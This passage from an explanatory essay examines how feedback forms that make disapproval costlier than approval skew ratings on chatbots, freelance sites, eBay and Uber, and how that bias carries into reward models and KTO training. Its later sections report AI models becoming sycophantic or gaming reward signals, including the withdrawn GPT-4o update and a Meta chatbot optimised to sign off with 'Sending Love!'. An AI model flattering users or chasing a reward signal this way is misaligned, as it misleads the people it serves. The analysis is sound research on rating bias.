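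| All messages | 2,745,078 | 82.0% | 2,249,600 | 495,500 |

The four kinds of thumbs-down add up to 55,798, of which about 28,600 fell on bad messages. So

thumbs-up as a share of all reactions = 51,338 ÷ (51,338 + 55,798) = 48%

good messages as a share of all messages = 2,249,600 ÷ 2,745,078 = 82%

bad messages that drew a thumbs-down = 28,600 ÷ 495,500 = 5.8%

good messages that drew a thumbs-up = 46,100 ÷ 2,249,600 = 2.0%.

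A bad message was nearly three times as likely to draw a complaint as a good one was to draw praise, although complaining took an extra click. Anyone who judged the bot by its thumbs would have thought it much worse than the crowdworkers did. (Percentages elsewhere in the same paper put thumbs-up at about 51 per cent of reactions, which makes little difference.)

Part of the gap between 82 and 48 per cent arose because users were more inclined to react to bad messages, so only 68 per cent of the messages with a reaction were good by the crowdworkers' standard. The rest, about 20 points, is disagreement over individual messages. The crowdworkers thought almost half of the messages given a thumbs-down were good, but only a tenth of those given a thumbs-up were bad. The users may often have been right, since the crowdworkers had to guess what a user wanted from the conversation. Disagreement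 was greatest over complaints marked "other", which may include both faults missing from the menu and careless clicks.

Users goading the bot don't explain the pattern. Xu and colleagues separated out conversations in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages, because many of these involved such users. In the remaining conversations, thumbs-up still made up only about 52 per cent of reactions, while crowdworkers rated 85.5 per cent of the bot's messages as good.

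### How far to trust the calculation

Meta's researchers did not report on a version without the menu, so the figures cannot show how many complaints it deterred. Without it, users might have pressed thumbs-down on 6 per cent of the bad messages, or on 15 per cent. The calculation shows only that feedback can lean towards complaint even when disapproval takes extra effort.

The crowdworkers may also have been lenient, since they too had to give a reason for marking a message as bad. If one in ten of the "good" messages in every row of the table was really bad, the share of bad messages that drew a thumbs-down would be 4.3 per cent instead of 5.8. If one in three was really bad, it would be 3.0 per cent, still above the 2.0 per cent of good messages that drew a thumbs-up. So if the errors were spread fairly evenly across the rows, considerable leniency would reduce the skew but not reverse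 it.

Only 31 per cent of users ever gave feedback, and they reacted to about 4 per cent of the messages. About 93 per cent of the bad messages drew no reaction. Some of that silence was disapproval, but some users may not have noticed the fault or minded it. People who tried an experimental chatbot in 2022 may also have been keener to catch its mistakes than people who now use one for work.

### When the rating lands on a person

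In online marketplaces, where people rate other people, nearly everyone gets top marks. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a site where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming, design and data entry. Between the start of 2007 and May 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars out of five, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33 to 85 per cent.

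The freelancers might have improved, so the researchers looked for a second measure of what employers thought. In April 2013 the site had begun asking employers whether they would hire the same person again, and had promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or to other employers. About 15 per cent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28 per cent publicly gave the same freelancer four stars or more. Employers almost never praised a freelancer in private and gave them a low rating in public.

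The form did not cause these false approvals, since the site asked every employer for stars and a written comment, whatever the verdict. A low rating was harder to give because of how the freelancer might respond and what it might do to her. She could not retaliate with a bad rating, because the site revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, but she could complain or refuse further work. Some employers told the site they feared retaliation, and others said they did not want to harm anyone. In another of the site's surveys, 20 per cent of respondents said they had felt pressure to be more positive in public.

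A later change to the site tested this explanation. After collecting private scores for ten months, the site began showing prospective employers each freelancer's average. Each average combined several employers' scores, so a freelancer could rarely tell who had given which. The private scores started to rise at once, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers were still close to anonymous, so the main difference was that a low score could now lose a freelancer work. The change applied to the whole site, so there was no control group, but the timing of the rise makes a coincidence unlikely.

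Filippas and colleagues also explain why the scores kept climbing. When most freelancers have 4.8 stars, four stars is a bad mark, so an employer who doesn't want to harm a freelancer gives five, which raises the average again. The researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from wording, so that they could estimate how much of the rise this accounts for. Later reviews had more stars than the model predicted from their wording, and the researchers attribute more than half of the rise over six years to falling standards. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data on.

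People rating chatbot replies mostly don't face these pressures, since nobody loses a job over a single thumbs-down and other users don't see it. Similarly, Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings of Amazon products and Yelp restaurants vary more because they are less personal. Annotators who check a colleague's labels are in a position more like the employers'. If their rejections count against the colleague, some may pass work they think is poor, even when rejecting it takes one click.

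### Uber's rule for four stars

Uber added a feedback form, not required for five-star ratings, to a system that already had these pressures. In *180 Days of Change* (2017), Uber told drivers that riders would soon have to give feedback on every trip they rated four stars or below. Riders would pick from ready-made reasons such as cleanliness, navigation or price, according to MobileSyrup's *Uber will soon make riders choose the reason they gave a four-star*.

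The rule clearly makes disapproval take more effort than approval, but it cannot have created Uber's high ratings. Filippas and colleagues cite research on Chicago in which nearly 90 per cent of UberX trips already had five stars in early 2017, months before Uber announced the rule. It would also be hard to isolate the rule's later effect, because at the same time Uber defined what each number of stars meant, reminded riders to rate each trip before requesting the next, and hid a rider's own updated rating until she had rated the driver.

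Asking for a reason can even make a low rating easier to give. Uber's *Updates to the Rating System* explains that on shared trips a rating below five stars doesn't count towards the driver's average if the rider blames the route or another passenger. A rider who disliked the trip but not the driver can therefore say so without lowering the driver's average. Choosing a reason takes an extra tap, but that may deter her less than worrying about hurting the driver would.

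Uber still tells riders on its help page that it will ask for anonymous feedback after any rating below five, with "Other" among the choices, and that drivers with low ratings may lose access to the platform. A driver's score is generally the average of his last 500 trips, so a rating of one star instead of five lowers it by 0.008. Few riders will calculate this, and a rider who believes her rating could threaten someone's income may well give a higher one than she otherwise would.

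### The silent buyers on eBay

On the freelance site, 82 per cent of eligible employers left a rating, so most unhappy employers must have left either an honest rating or a falsely positive one. Unhappy eBay buyers seem to have stayed silent more often. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) examined 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002. Buyers commented on 68 per cent of them, and 99 per cent of those comments were positive.

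From how often each side commented, and when, Dellarocas and Wood estimated that only 78.9 per cent of buyers were satisfied. Another 20.4 per cent were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7 per cent very dissatisfied. These estimates also show what silence usually meant:

dissatisfied buyers = 20.4 + 0.7 = 21.1% of auctions

buyers who left a neutral or negative comment = 0.7%

dissatisfied buyers who said nothing = 21.1 − 0.7 = 20.4%

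all buyers who said nothing = 32.2%

dissatisfied share of silent buyers = 20.4 ÷ 32.2 = 63%.

A simpler version of their model, which ignores timing, gives a share of 55 per cent. In both versions, a silent buyer was more likely to be unhappy than happy. With BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers rated 82.5 per cent of the messages without a reaction as good, almost the same share as for all messages. Silence can be strong evidence about quality when most satisfied people leave feedback, but it is weak evidence when nearly everyone is silent.

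Most of the missing complaints on eBay were mild. When the seller had not yet commented, about 68 per cent of satisfied buyers left praise and about 79 per cent of very dissatisfied buyers complained (the plausible range for the second figure is 52 to 97 per cent). Only 3 per cent of mildly dissatisfied buyers said so. If chatbot users behave in the same way, developers will hear about very bad replies but seldom about the many mediocre ones.

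Sellers could rate buyers too, which affected the feedback buyers gave. After a seller had praised them, satisfied buyers became more likely to praise the seller in return, and mildly dissatisfied buyers became even less likely to comment. Very dissatisfied buyers became more likely to complain, probably because the seller could comment only once and so could no longer retaliate. Buyers could thus gain a good reputation in return for praise, an incentive that chatbot users lack.

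These estimates come from a model, because nobody asked the buyers who left no feedback what they thought. The model assumes that people who comment are honest, which looks doubtful given that unhappy employers on the freelance site often gave high marks. If some eBay buyers also praised sellers they were unhappy with, the true number of dissatisfied buyers was probably higher than estimated.

Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a commentary on later research, reports that of 44 million American eBay transactions in October 2011, 0.39 per cent received negative feedback, while buyers opened a formal dispute over 1 per cent. So even if every negative rating came from a buyer with a dispute, about three in five disputes led to no negative rating. Opening a dispute presumably takes more work than leaving a rating, so laziness evidently doesn't explain the missing ratings.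 But a dispute can get the buyer's money back, whereas the researchers believe buyers fear that a negative rating could lead to harassment or even lawsuits.

### What is lost with the complaints

In *The Value of Bad Ratings*, Keser and Späth (2020) tested in a laboratory what happens when nobody can complain. In each of 20 rounds, one player could send up to ten units of money to a partner, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The partner then decided how much to give back, and the sender could rate him for the benefit of later senders. Senders could rate a partner as good or bad in one version, only as good in another, and only as bad in a third. In every version they could also give no rating.

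Keser and Späth point out that the praise-only version imitates a system in which the drawbacks of giving a negative rating deter people from giving one. Senders in that version trusted their partners with significantly less money than senders in either of the other two. Removing praise but keeping criticism made no significant difference. One likely reason for the lower trust in the praise-only version is that a partner with no rating could have behaved badly, behaved unremarkably or received no money from anyone.

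The result applies only partly to a developer reading feedback logs, because she is not choosing whom to trust with money. But she faces the same ambiguity if a form suppresses most thumbs-down ratings. She cannot tell whether a reply without a thumbs-up was bad, ordinary or unread, and collecting more praise will not resolve this.

### Praise for a learner that plays badly

Praise can also dominate where there is no form, no public score and nobody to offend. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to make cake batter and put it in the oven. People dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, so both took the same effort. They earned $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie later did the task alone, which gave them a reason to teach her properly. Most still gave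 mainly positive messages in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly.

Thomaz and Breazeal offer two explanations. People may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and a few said they expected her to learn better from praise. Or they may have stopped sending negative messages because the learning method did not make Sophie react at once, so the messages had no visible effect. BlenderBot 3, by contrast, apologised after a thumbs-down, which may have encouraged its users to keep complaining, though nobody has tested this.

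Some of the positive messages were probably suggestions rather than judgments. People could attach a message to an object, and over half of them often attached one to an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it yet, so they seem to have meant that she should pick it up next. The software treated these suggestions as rewards for what she had just done.

People have been similarly generous to other learning agents. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, a 2025 paper on training robots, describes an earlier study in which 17 per cent of participants kept praising an agent that was learning Tetris, even though it played terribly. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, show that such generosity can stop an agent from finishing its task. Suppose a trainer gives 2 points for a step towards the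 goal and takes away 1 for a step back. An agent that steps forward and back again gains 1 point each time and can repeat this forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the game, so the agent stops earning points. If the agent values distant rewards as much as immediate ones, it does best by never reaching the goal.

Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits. For tasks that end at a goal, they recommend agents that care mostly about immediate rewards. They could also reduce the problem, and sometimes remove it, by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal.

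*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on text-generating systems, lists this positivity among its pitfalls. But the studies it cites concern people training agents, who can watch the agent improve as they train it. Chatbot users normally see no sign that their ratings have taught the model anything, so they have less reason to encourage it. BlenderBot 3's nearly even split suggests that the survey's warning may not apply to chatbots in general.

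### What seems to set the direction

The table shows the circumstances in which each group gave ratings. "Lean" compares the ratings with the best available evidence of what people thought or how good the work was.

| Setting | Could a low rating hurt a person? | Who could see it? | How much feedback? | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | No | Not other users | 4% of messages | Complaint |
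| Freelance site, public stars | Yes | Everyone | 82% of employers | Praise |
| eBay coin auctions | Yes | Everyone | 68% of buyers | Praise |
| Sophie's kitchen | No, though it may have felt that way | Sophie and the researchers | 77 messages per 100 actions | Praise |

The best evidence is for the effect of harm to a person, because the freelance site changed the consequences of its private scores while the same kind of employers kept giving them. The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of harm, because a public rating usually does more damage and also exposes the person who gave it. The freelance site kept individual scores largely hidden when it published the averages, so employers appear to have cared about the damage even when they had little to fear for themselves.

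The option to stay silent probably matters too, though none of these studies varied it. When feedback is optional and few people give it, most comes from people with strong feelings, and with BlenderBot 3 these people often had a complaint. When a site urges everyone to rate, mildly unhappy people who would rather have said nothing also respond. Some will be candid, but others will choose whatever answer causes the least trouble. A company that forces every user to rate may therefore replace silent disapproval with false approval, which is harder to detect. But none of these conditions is decisive, since Sophie's trainers leaned towards praise even though they could do no harm and were free to send nothing.

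The condition with the least evidence is whether the product records a thumbs-down before or after the extra step. In Xu and colleagues' counts, every thumbs-down has a reason. Either users had to choose one, or the counts leave out those who closed the menu without choosing. If the counts leave them out, BlenderBot 3 received even more complaints than the table shows.

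## What does the extra cost of disapproval do to a reward model?

A developer who trains a reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually has only the answers and their ratings. If the feedback form has made the ratings too favourable, the model will learn to give scores that are too high. Developers mostly use these scores to choose between answers to the same prompt, so a uniform increase does little harm, but an increase that favours some answers over others does more.

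A simple mathematical model illustrates when each of these happens. It does not come from a published study, and nobody appears to have measured its quantities for language model feedback.

### When is a complaint worth the trouble?

Let *u* be the quality of an answer as a rater perceives it, *t* the quality she expects, and *c* the extra cost of disapproval. All three are in the same units, so *c* is how far an answer must fall short before she thinks a complaint is worth the trouble. She disapproves only if the shortfall, *t* − *u*, is greater than *c*. Her impressions vary from one occasion to the next, so she won't always give the same answer the same verdict. If they vary in the way that produces the S-shaped curve σ, then

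log-odds of approval = *b*(*u* − *t* + *c*).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the number of approvals divided by the number of disapprovals. A value of 0 means 50 per cent approval, 1 means 73 per cent and 2 means 88 per cent. The sensitivity *b* measures how sharply verdicts respond to quality. If *b* is 1 and an answer is exactly as good as raters expect, half of them approve when the extra cost of disapproval is 0, and 73 per cent approve when it is 1.

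A reward model trained to predict approval will learn these log-odds as its scores. Since *b* and *t* are the same for every answer, it ranks answers by *u* + *c*. We cannot tell from the verdicts alone how much of a score comes from quality and how much from the bother of complaining.

If *c* is the same for every answer, ranking by *u* + *c* gives the same order as ranking by *u*. But the cost makes each rating of a good answer less informative. Suppose *t* is 0 and two answers have qualities of 1 and 2. Without the cost, 73 per cent of raters approve of the first answer and 88 per cent approve of the second. With a cost of 2, those figures rise to 95 and 98 per cent. The developer then needs about five times as many ratings to tell the answers apart with the same confidence.

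The effect reverses for poor answers, which the cost makes easier to tell apart. Two answers with qualities of −2 and −1 get 12 and 27 per cent approval without the cost, and 50 and 73 per cent with it. A product good enough to release probably gives more acceptable answers than poor ones, so in practice the cost is more likely to increase the number of ratings needed than to reduce it.

A uniform rise also matters when developers compare scores with a fixed standard. To build training data, Nie and colleagues generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one only if it reached a set threshold. If a form raised all the scores there, more mediocre replies would pass until somebody raised the threshold too.

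### Faults that are hard to put into words

The ranking itself can go wrong when *c* differs between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks how to appeal a parking fine. Answer A is sound except for a wrong deadline, an error she can easily report. Answer B gets the deadline right but recommends an argument that will weaken her case, a flaw that is much harder to explain.

Let *b* be 1 and *t* be 0. Answer A has a quality of 1.0 and an extra cost of 0.2, while answer B has a quality of 0.5 and an extra cost of 1.0. If both extra costs were 0, 73 per cent of raters would approve of A and 62 per cent of B. With the form, the reward model learns a score of 1.2 for A (77 per cent approval) and 1.5 for B (82 per cent), so it scores the worse answer higher. The order reverses whenever B's extra cost exceeds A's by more than A's quality exceeds B's. Collecting more ratings would only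 make the developer more certain of the wrong order, because every new rater faces the same form.

The extra effort of disapproval can also vary between answers in ways that help. A rater who wants to reject a flawless answer has to invent a fault, which may be harder than reporting a real one. The form would then raise the scores of flawless answers too, and the reward model would separate them more clearly from answers with obvious errors. But the form also undeservedly raises the scores of answers whose real faults are hard to describe, bringing them closer to the scores of good answers.

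The extra effort of disapproval does less damage when it varies only between prompts. If every fault in a legal answer takes a paragraph to explain and every fault in a sum takes one number, legal answers will all score too high, but their order won't change. A developer can still pick the best answer to a legal question, but if she compares approval rates across topics, she may wrongly conclude that her model is better at law than at arithmetic.

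### What silence adds

Raters who say nothing distort the scores in a different way from raters who approve falsely. Let *p* be the share of people who like an answer, *a* the rate at which they give feedback, and *d* the rate at which people who dislike it do. The records then contain *p* × *a* approvals for every (1 − *p*) × *d* disapprovals, so

log-odds of approval among recorded reactions = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + log(*a* ÷ *d*).

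The last term is the offset from silence. If a form halves *d*, every score rises by log 2, or about 0.7. The offset can be negative. For BlenderBot 3, the estimated rates of 2.0 per cent for *a* and 5.8 per cent for *d* give an offset of about −1.1. As long as *a* and *d* are the same for every answer, the offset does not change the ranking.

Silence also preserves the distances between scores, while false approval may distort them. The threshold model assumes that raters mostly hold back mild objections. Suppose instead that half of the raters who dislike an answer avoid the form, however bad the answer is. The table compares the results when those raters approve the answer and when they stay silent.

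| Honest approval | Recorded approval if they approve falsely | Recorded approval if they say nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 80% | 90% | 89% |

The log-odds of the best and worst answers differ by 2.8 both in the honest ratings and when the unhappy raters stay silent. When those raters approve falsely, the difference shrinks to 1.8. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but it scores a bad answer as only moderately worse than a good one.

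In practice, *a* and *d* probably differ between answers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) treats thumbs as data missing not at random, meaning that whether a rating is absent depends on what it would have been. It therefore gives each topic its own response rates for positive and negative opinions. The rates could also differ between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose 80 per cent of people like each of two answers, but one ends with a warm goodbye that doubles its rate of thumbs-up. That answer's score rises by 0.7, as much as it would if 89 per cent of people liked it.

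### When no reaction counts as a negative one

Some developers avoid asking for disapproval at all. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a reward model that Meta trained on heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a message to pick a heart, and about 0.1 per cent of messages received one. The researchers labelled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, then trained the model to predict the label from the conversation.

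Because hearts were so rare, the share of hearted messages was increased to 10 per cent of the million training examples. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 and so adds about 4.7 to every log-odds score. Since every score rises by the same amount, the change doesn't affect which of two replies scores higher.

Treating all other messages as failures is riskier. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not react, and that some responses are more likely to draw a reaction than others. Han and colleagues ran into this problem with refusals. Users rarely send hearts to a chatbot that has declined a request, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract the error.

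Hearts have no complaint form, so the form can't be the cause here. Removing the thumbs-down button therefore doesn't fix the problem of disapproval taking extra effort.

### Choosing between two answers

Comparisons avoid much of the problem. If a rater picks the better of two answers and either choice takes one click, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*b*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))).

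Both *c* and the expected quality *t* have dropped out. In the parking example, raters would choose A 62 per cent of the time, and the reward model would learn the right order. However, the extra cost can affect the result again if the task includes more than a simple choice.

Many tasks let raters say that both answers are bad. If they must then write a better one, as Meta's annotators had to for its AI characters, some will pick the less bad answer instead. That comparison may still be correct, so it needn't train the reward model to prefer the worse answer. But the developer doesn't learn that both answers were bad, and she doesn't get the better one that the rater would have written.

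A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot use a "both bad" verdict, because it learns only the differences between scores. Researchers often discard such verdicts. For example, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, 2026) removed ties and pairs with two bad answers before analysing 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers.

A rater may also have to say how strong her preference is. If "much better" requires an explanation and "slightly better" does not, she may understate large differences. A reward model trained to score responses further apart when the preference is stronger will then make some gaps too narrow, especially where the reason for the preference is hard to explain. This doesn't happen if the developer uses only the direction of each choice.

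Software sometimes suggests which answer is better and asks the rater to confirm it. If she must justify overriding the suggestion, then

log-odds of keeping the suggested answer = *b*(*u*(suggested) − *u*(other) + *c*).

When two answers are equally good and the cost and *b* are both 1, the rater keeps the suggested answer 73 per cent of the time. If the software tends to suggest the longer answer, the reward model will learn to favour length, even if the raters don't care about it. Suggesting an answer at random would prevent this, because each answer would benefit equally often, but the choices would provide less information about quality.

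Finally, a developer can build pairs out of thumbs. She finds two answers to the same prompt, one with a thumbs-up and one with a thumbs-down, and records the first as the winner. If different people rated them independently, the log-odds that A wins such a pair are

*b*(*u*(A) + *c*(A) − *u*(B) − *c*(B)).

Any cost that A and B share cancels out, as does a shared offset from silence, but a difference in cost remains. In the parking example, B wins 57 per cent of these pairs. Although the data are in the form of comparisons, they keep the error that real comparisons would have avoided.

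### What class weights can and cannot repair

Developers can also train a language model directly on single verdicts. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a widely cited way of doing this, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. KTO needs no separate reward model. It takes an answer's implied reward *r* to be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write it than it was before this training. It compares *r* with a reference point *z*, which reflects how far the model has moved overall, and assigns each example a value:

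value of an approved answer = λ(D) × σ(β(*r* − *z*))

value of a disapproved answer = λ(U) × σ(β(*z* − *r*)).

Training maximises the total, so it raises *r* for approved answers and lowers it for disapproved ones. β controls how soon further changes in *r* stop adding much to the total. The weights λ(D) and λ(U) control how much desirable and undesirable answers count.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best when λ(D) times the number of approvals is between 1 and 1.5 times λ(U) times the number of disapprovals. A developer with 9,000 approvals and 1,000 disapprovals could therefore leave λ(D) at 1 and set λ(U) between 6 and 9. The researchers add that a higher weight on disapprovals may suit tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic language.

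Weights like these can correct a uniform shift. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that when the model being trained is a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting such outcomes, with the λs as class weights. In ordinary logistic regression, counting every disapproval twice lowers every log-odds score by log 2, which exactly cancels the shift caused by a form that deters half of the complaints.

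Similarly, the KTO formulas imply that if *z* stays fixed, training makes an answer that many people have rated more likely when λ(D) × approvals is greater than λ(U) × disapprovals, and less likely when it is smaller. Suppose only 30 per cent of raters would honestly approve of an answer. In the threshold model with *b* at 1, an extra cost of 1 for disapproval raises the approval rate to 54 per cent, so equal weights would train the model to give the answer more often. Setting λ(U) to about 2.7 times λ(D) would correct this for every answer with the same cost.

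But no single pair of weights can correct a cost that differs between answers. Suppose 80 per cent of all verdicts in a dataset are approvals and the developer balances the two sides by setting λ(U) to 4 and λ(D) to 1. The parking answers then fare as follows:

| | Approval | Weighted approvals per 100 ratings | Weighted disapprovals per 100 ratings | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (better) | 77% | 77 | 93 | Less likely |
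| B (worse) | 82% | 82 | 73 | More likely |

The weights work as intended for the dataset as a whole, but the model learns to give the worse answer.

Reweighting also can't recover missing information. If the form has reduced 100 complaints to 10, counting each one ten times restores the total but doesn't recover the 90 different faults that went unreported. Reweighting can't identify false approvals either, because the same weight applies to every approval.

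To test the effect of imbalance, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 per cent of the approved answers and adjusted the weights. KTO still did better than direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs. But the researchers chose the discarded answers at random. A form that discourages complaints removes some kinds of complaint more than others, and the experiment doesn't test the effect of that uneven loss.

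One feature of KTO might protect against false approvals. The method learns little from an example whose implied reward is already extreme, so an approval has little influence if the model has become very unlikely to write the approved answer. KTO's developers suggest that this helps it ignore mislabelled data, but warn that it may also ignore correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn. It would probably do little about approvals that doubtful raters give because disapproving takes more work, since the model may not be unlikely to write those answers.

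Changing the weights to undo a bias may also make the model worse at something else. In one of the paper's tests, lowering λ(D) from 1 to 0.5 cut a model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5.

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues converted existing pairs into single verdicts by treating every winner as desirable and every loser as undesirable, an assumption they call naive. The loser of a close contest may be a good answer, so this conversion can produce false disapprovals, the opposite of the error produced by a form that makes disapproval more work than approval.

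### Faults that raters miss or excuse

In the threshold model, *u* is the quality the rater perceives, which may differ from the actual quality. If she overlooks a fault, *u* is too high and the reward model's score rises, just as it does when *c* is high. The two causes need different remedies, because shortening a form doesn't help raters notice faults.

Mistakes are particularly hard to notice in confident writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer in different tones. Crowdworkers said whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused.

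| Tone | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error and acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased, but these limitations don't easily explain a gap as large as that between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent. The crowdworkers answered yes or no for each type of error, so reporting one took no extra typing. Checking a fact did take work, since they were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google.

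A separate group's ratings of the answers' overall quality rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). In another part of the study, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. So a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to prefer a confident mistake to an honest refusal, even if the feedback form treats approval and disapproval alike.

Citations can have a similar effect. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported the text made an answer more popular (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations did almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the text had no clear effect. Users can see at a glance that an answer has many sources, but they have to open a source to discover that it is irrelevant.

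Experts seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, found that its users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues reanalysed its votes, controlling for the answers' length and content. A typical increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a typical increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, annotators who had a PhD or were studying for one also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

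These effects may combine with the extra work of disapproving. A reader who suspects that a confident, well-referenced answer is wrong has to check it before she can explain the error. If the form requires an explanation only for a thumbs-down, she has one more reason to let the answer pass. None of these studies varied whether the form required an explanation, so they don't show how large the combined effect would be.

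### How optimisation amplifies a small tilt

Errors in a reward model grow when developers train a language model to score well. In the idealised version of this training, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(*k* × score),

where *k* is the strength of the optimisation. Adding a constant to every score multiplies everything by the same factor, which drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A uniform cost therefore remains harmless at this stage, while a difference in cost gets steadily more harmful. The table assumes that the model originally gives the two parking answers equally often and gives no others.

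| Strength of optimisation, *k* | Share of better answer A if scores reflect quality alone | Share of A if scores include the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 43% |
| 5 | 92% | 18% |
| 10 | 99% | 5% |

Even a small bias in ratings can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a case where stress makes raters favour comforting answers. If a fifth of the judgments shift by 15 percentage points, overall preference for such an answer rises from 50 to 53 per cent, and its lead in the learned scores grows by 0.12. With *k* at 10, this multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3. The effect of stress is only a hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, including one that a feedback form causes. Hiring more raters would not remove that bias if they all used the same form.

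Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the same formula to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They proved that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(*k* × score) than answers that don't. When optimisation is weak, this amounts to comparing average scores, but when it is strong, a few answers with extremely high scores can decide the outcome. The original model must also show the behaviour sometimes but not always, because this kind of optimisation can only shift probability between answers the model already gives.

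They traced the difference in scores to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it, and its size depends on the average log-odds over those comparisons. A bias can therefore affect the reward model without showing up in most comparisons, and a few very lopsided results can outweigh many narrow ones.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more responses,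 sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

The same mathematics would apply to faults that are hard to describe, if raters do let them pass more often. This is an inference from the theory, since the experiment concerned agreement and did not involve a feedback form. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a response agrees with a false belief. A similar penalty for hard-to-describe faults would need software that can detect them.

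In Nie and colleagues' work on Meta's AI characters, the reward model scored the twelfth version of the model above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on internal test conversations. When real users tried it, one measure of engagement was flat and another fell by 2.9 per cent. The researchers concluded that they had optimised the model so far that the reward model's scores became unreliable, and they now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. They don't attribute the failure to biased ratings, so it is evidence of the danger of strong optimisation in general.

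Preference data are not the only source of such behaviour, and perhaps not the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that optimisation can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers receive higher rewards. A developer who finds a fault in a finished model therefore shouldn't assume that her raters or feedback form caused it.

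### Thumbs in the GPT-4o update

The best-known case in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have distorted training is the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI suspects that adding these ratings to the reward signals made the problem worse.

Han and colleagues' work on hearts shows more clearly how an added signal can do this, because they changed only its weight. They trained three models with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the heart-based reward and fixed weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In a randomised trial, users sent 9.7 per cent more hearts to the model with a weight of 0.1 than to the model without the signal, and 28 per cent more to the model with a weight of 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores also fell. The models became more cheerful, and when the researchers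 optimised too hard for hearts, the model began to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Before this, the heart-based reward model had predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users sent hearts. That correlation could not show whether a reply that earned a heart was also correct or safe.

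OpenAI's testing had a similar weakness. Its trials with small groups of users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. If flattery wins thumbs-up, it will raise both a reward based on those ratings and the results of a trial that counts them, so the trial is a poor check on the training. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was for sycophancy. It has since said that it would add one and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

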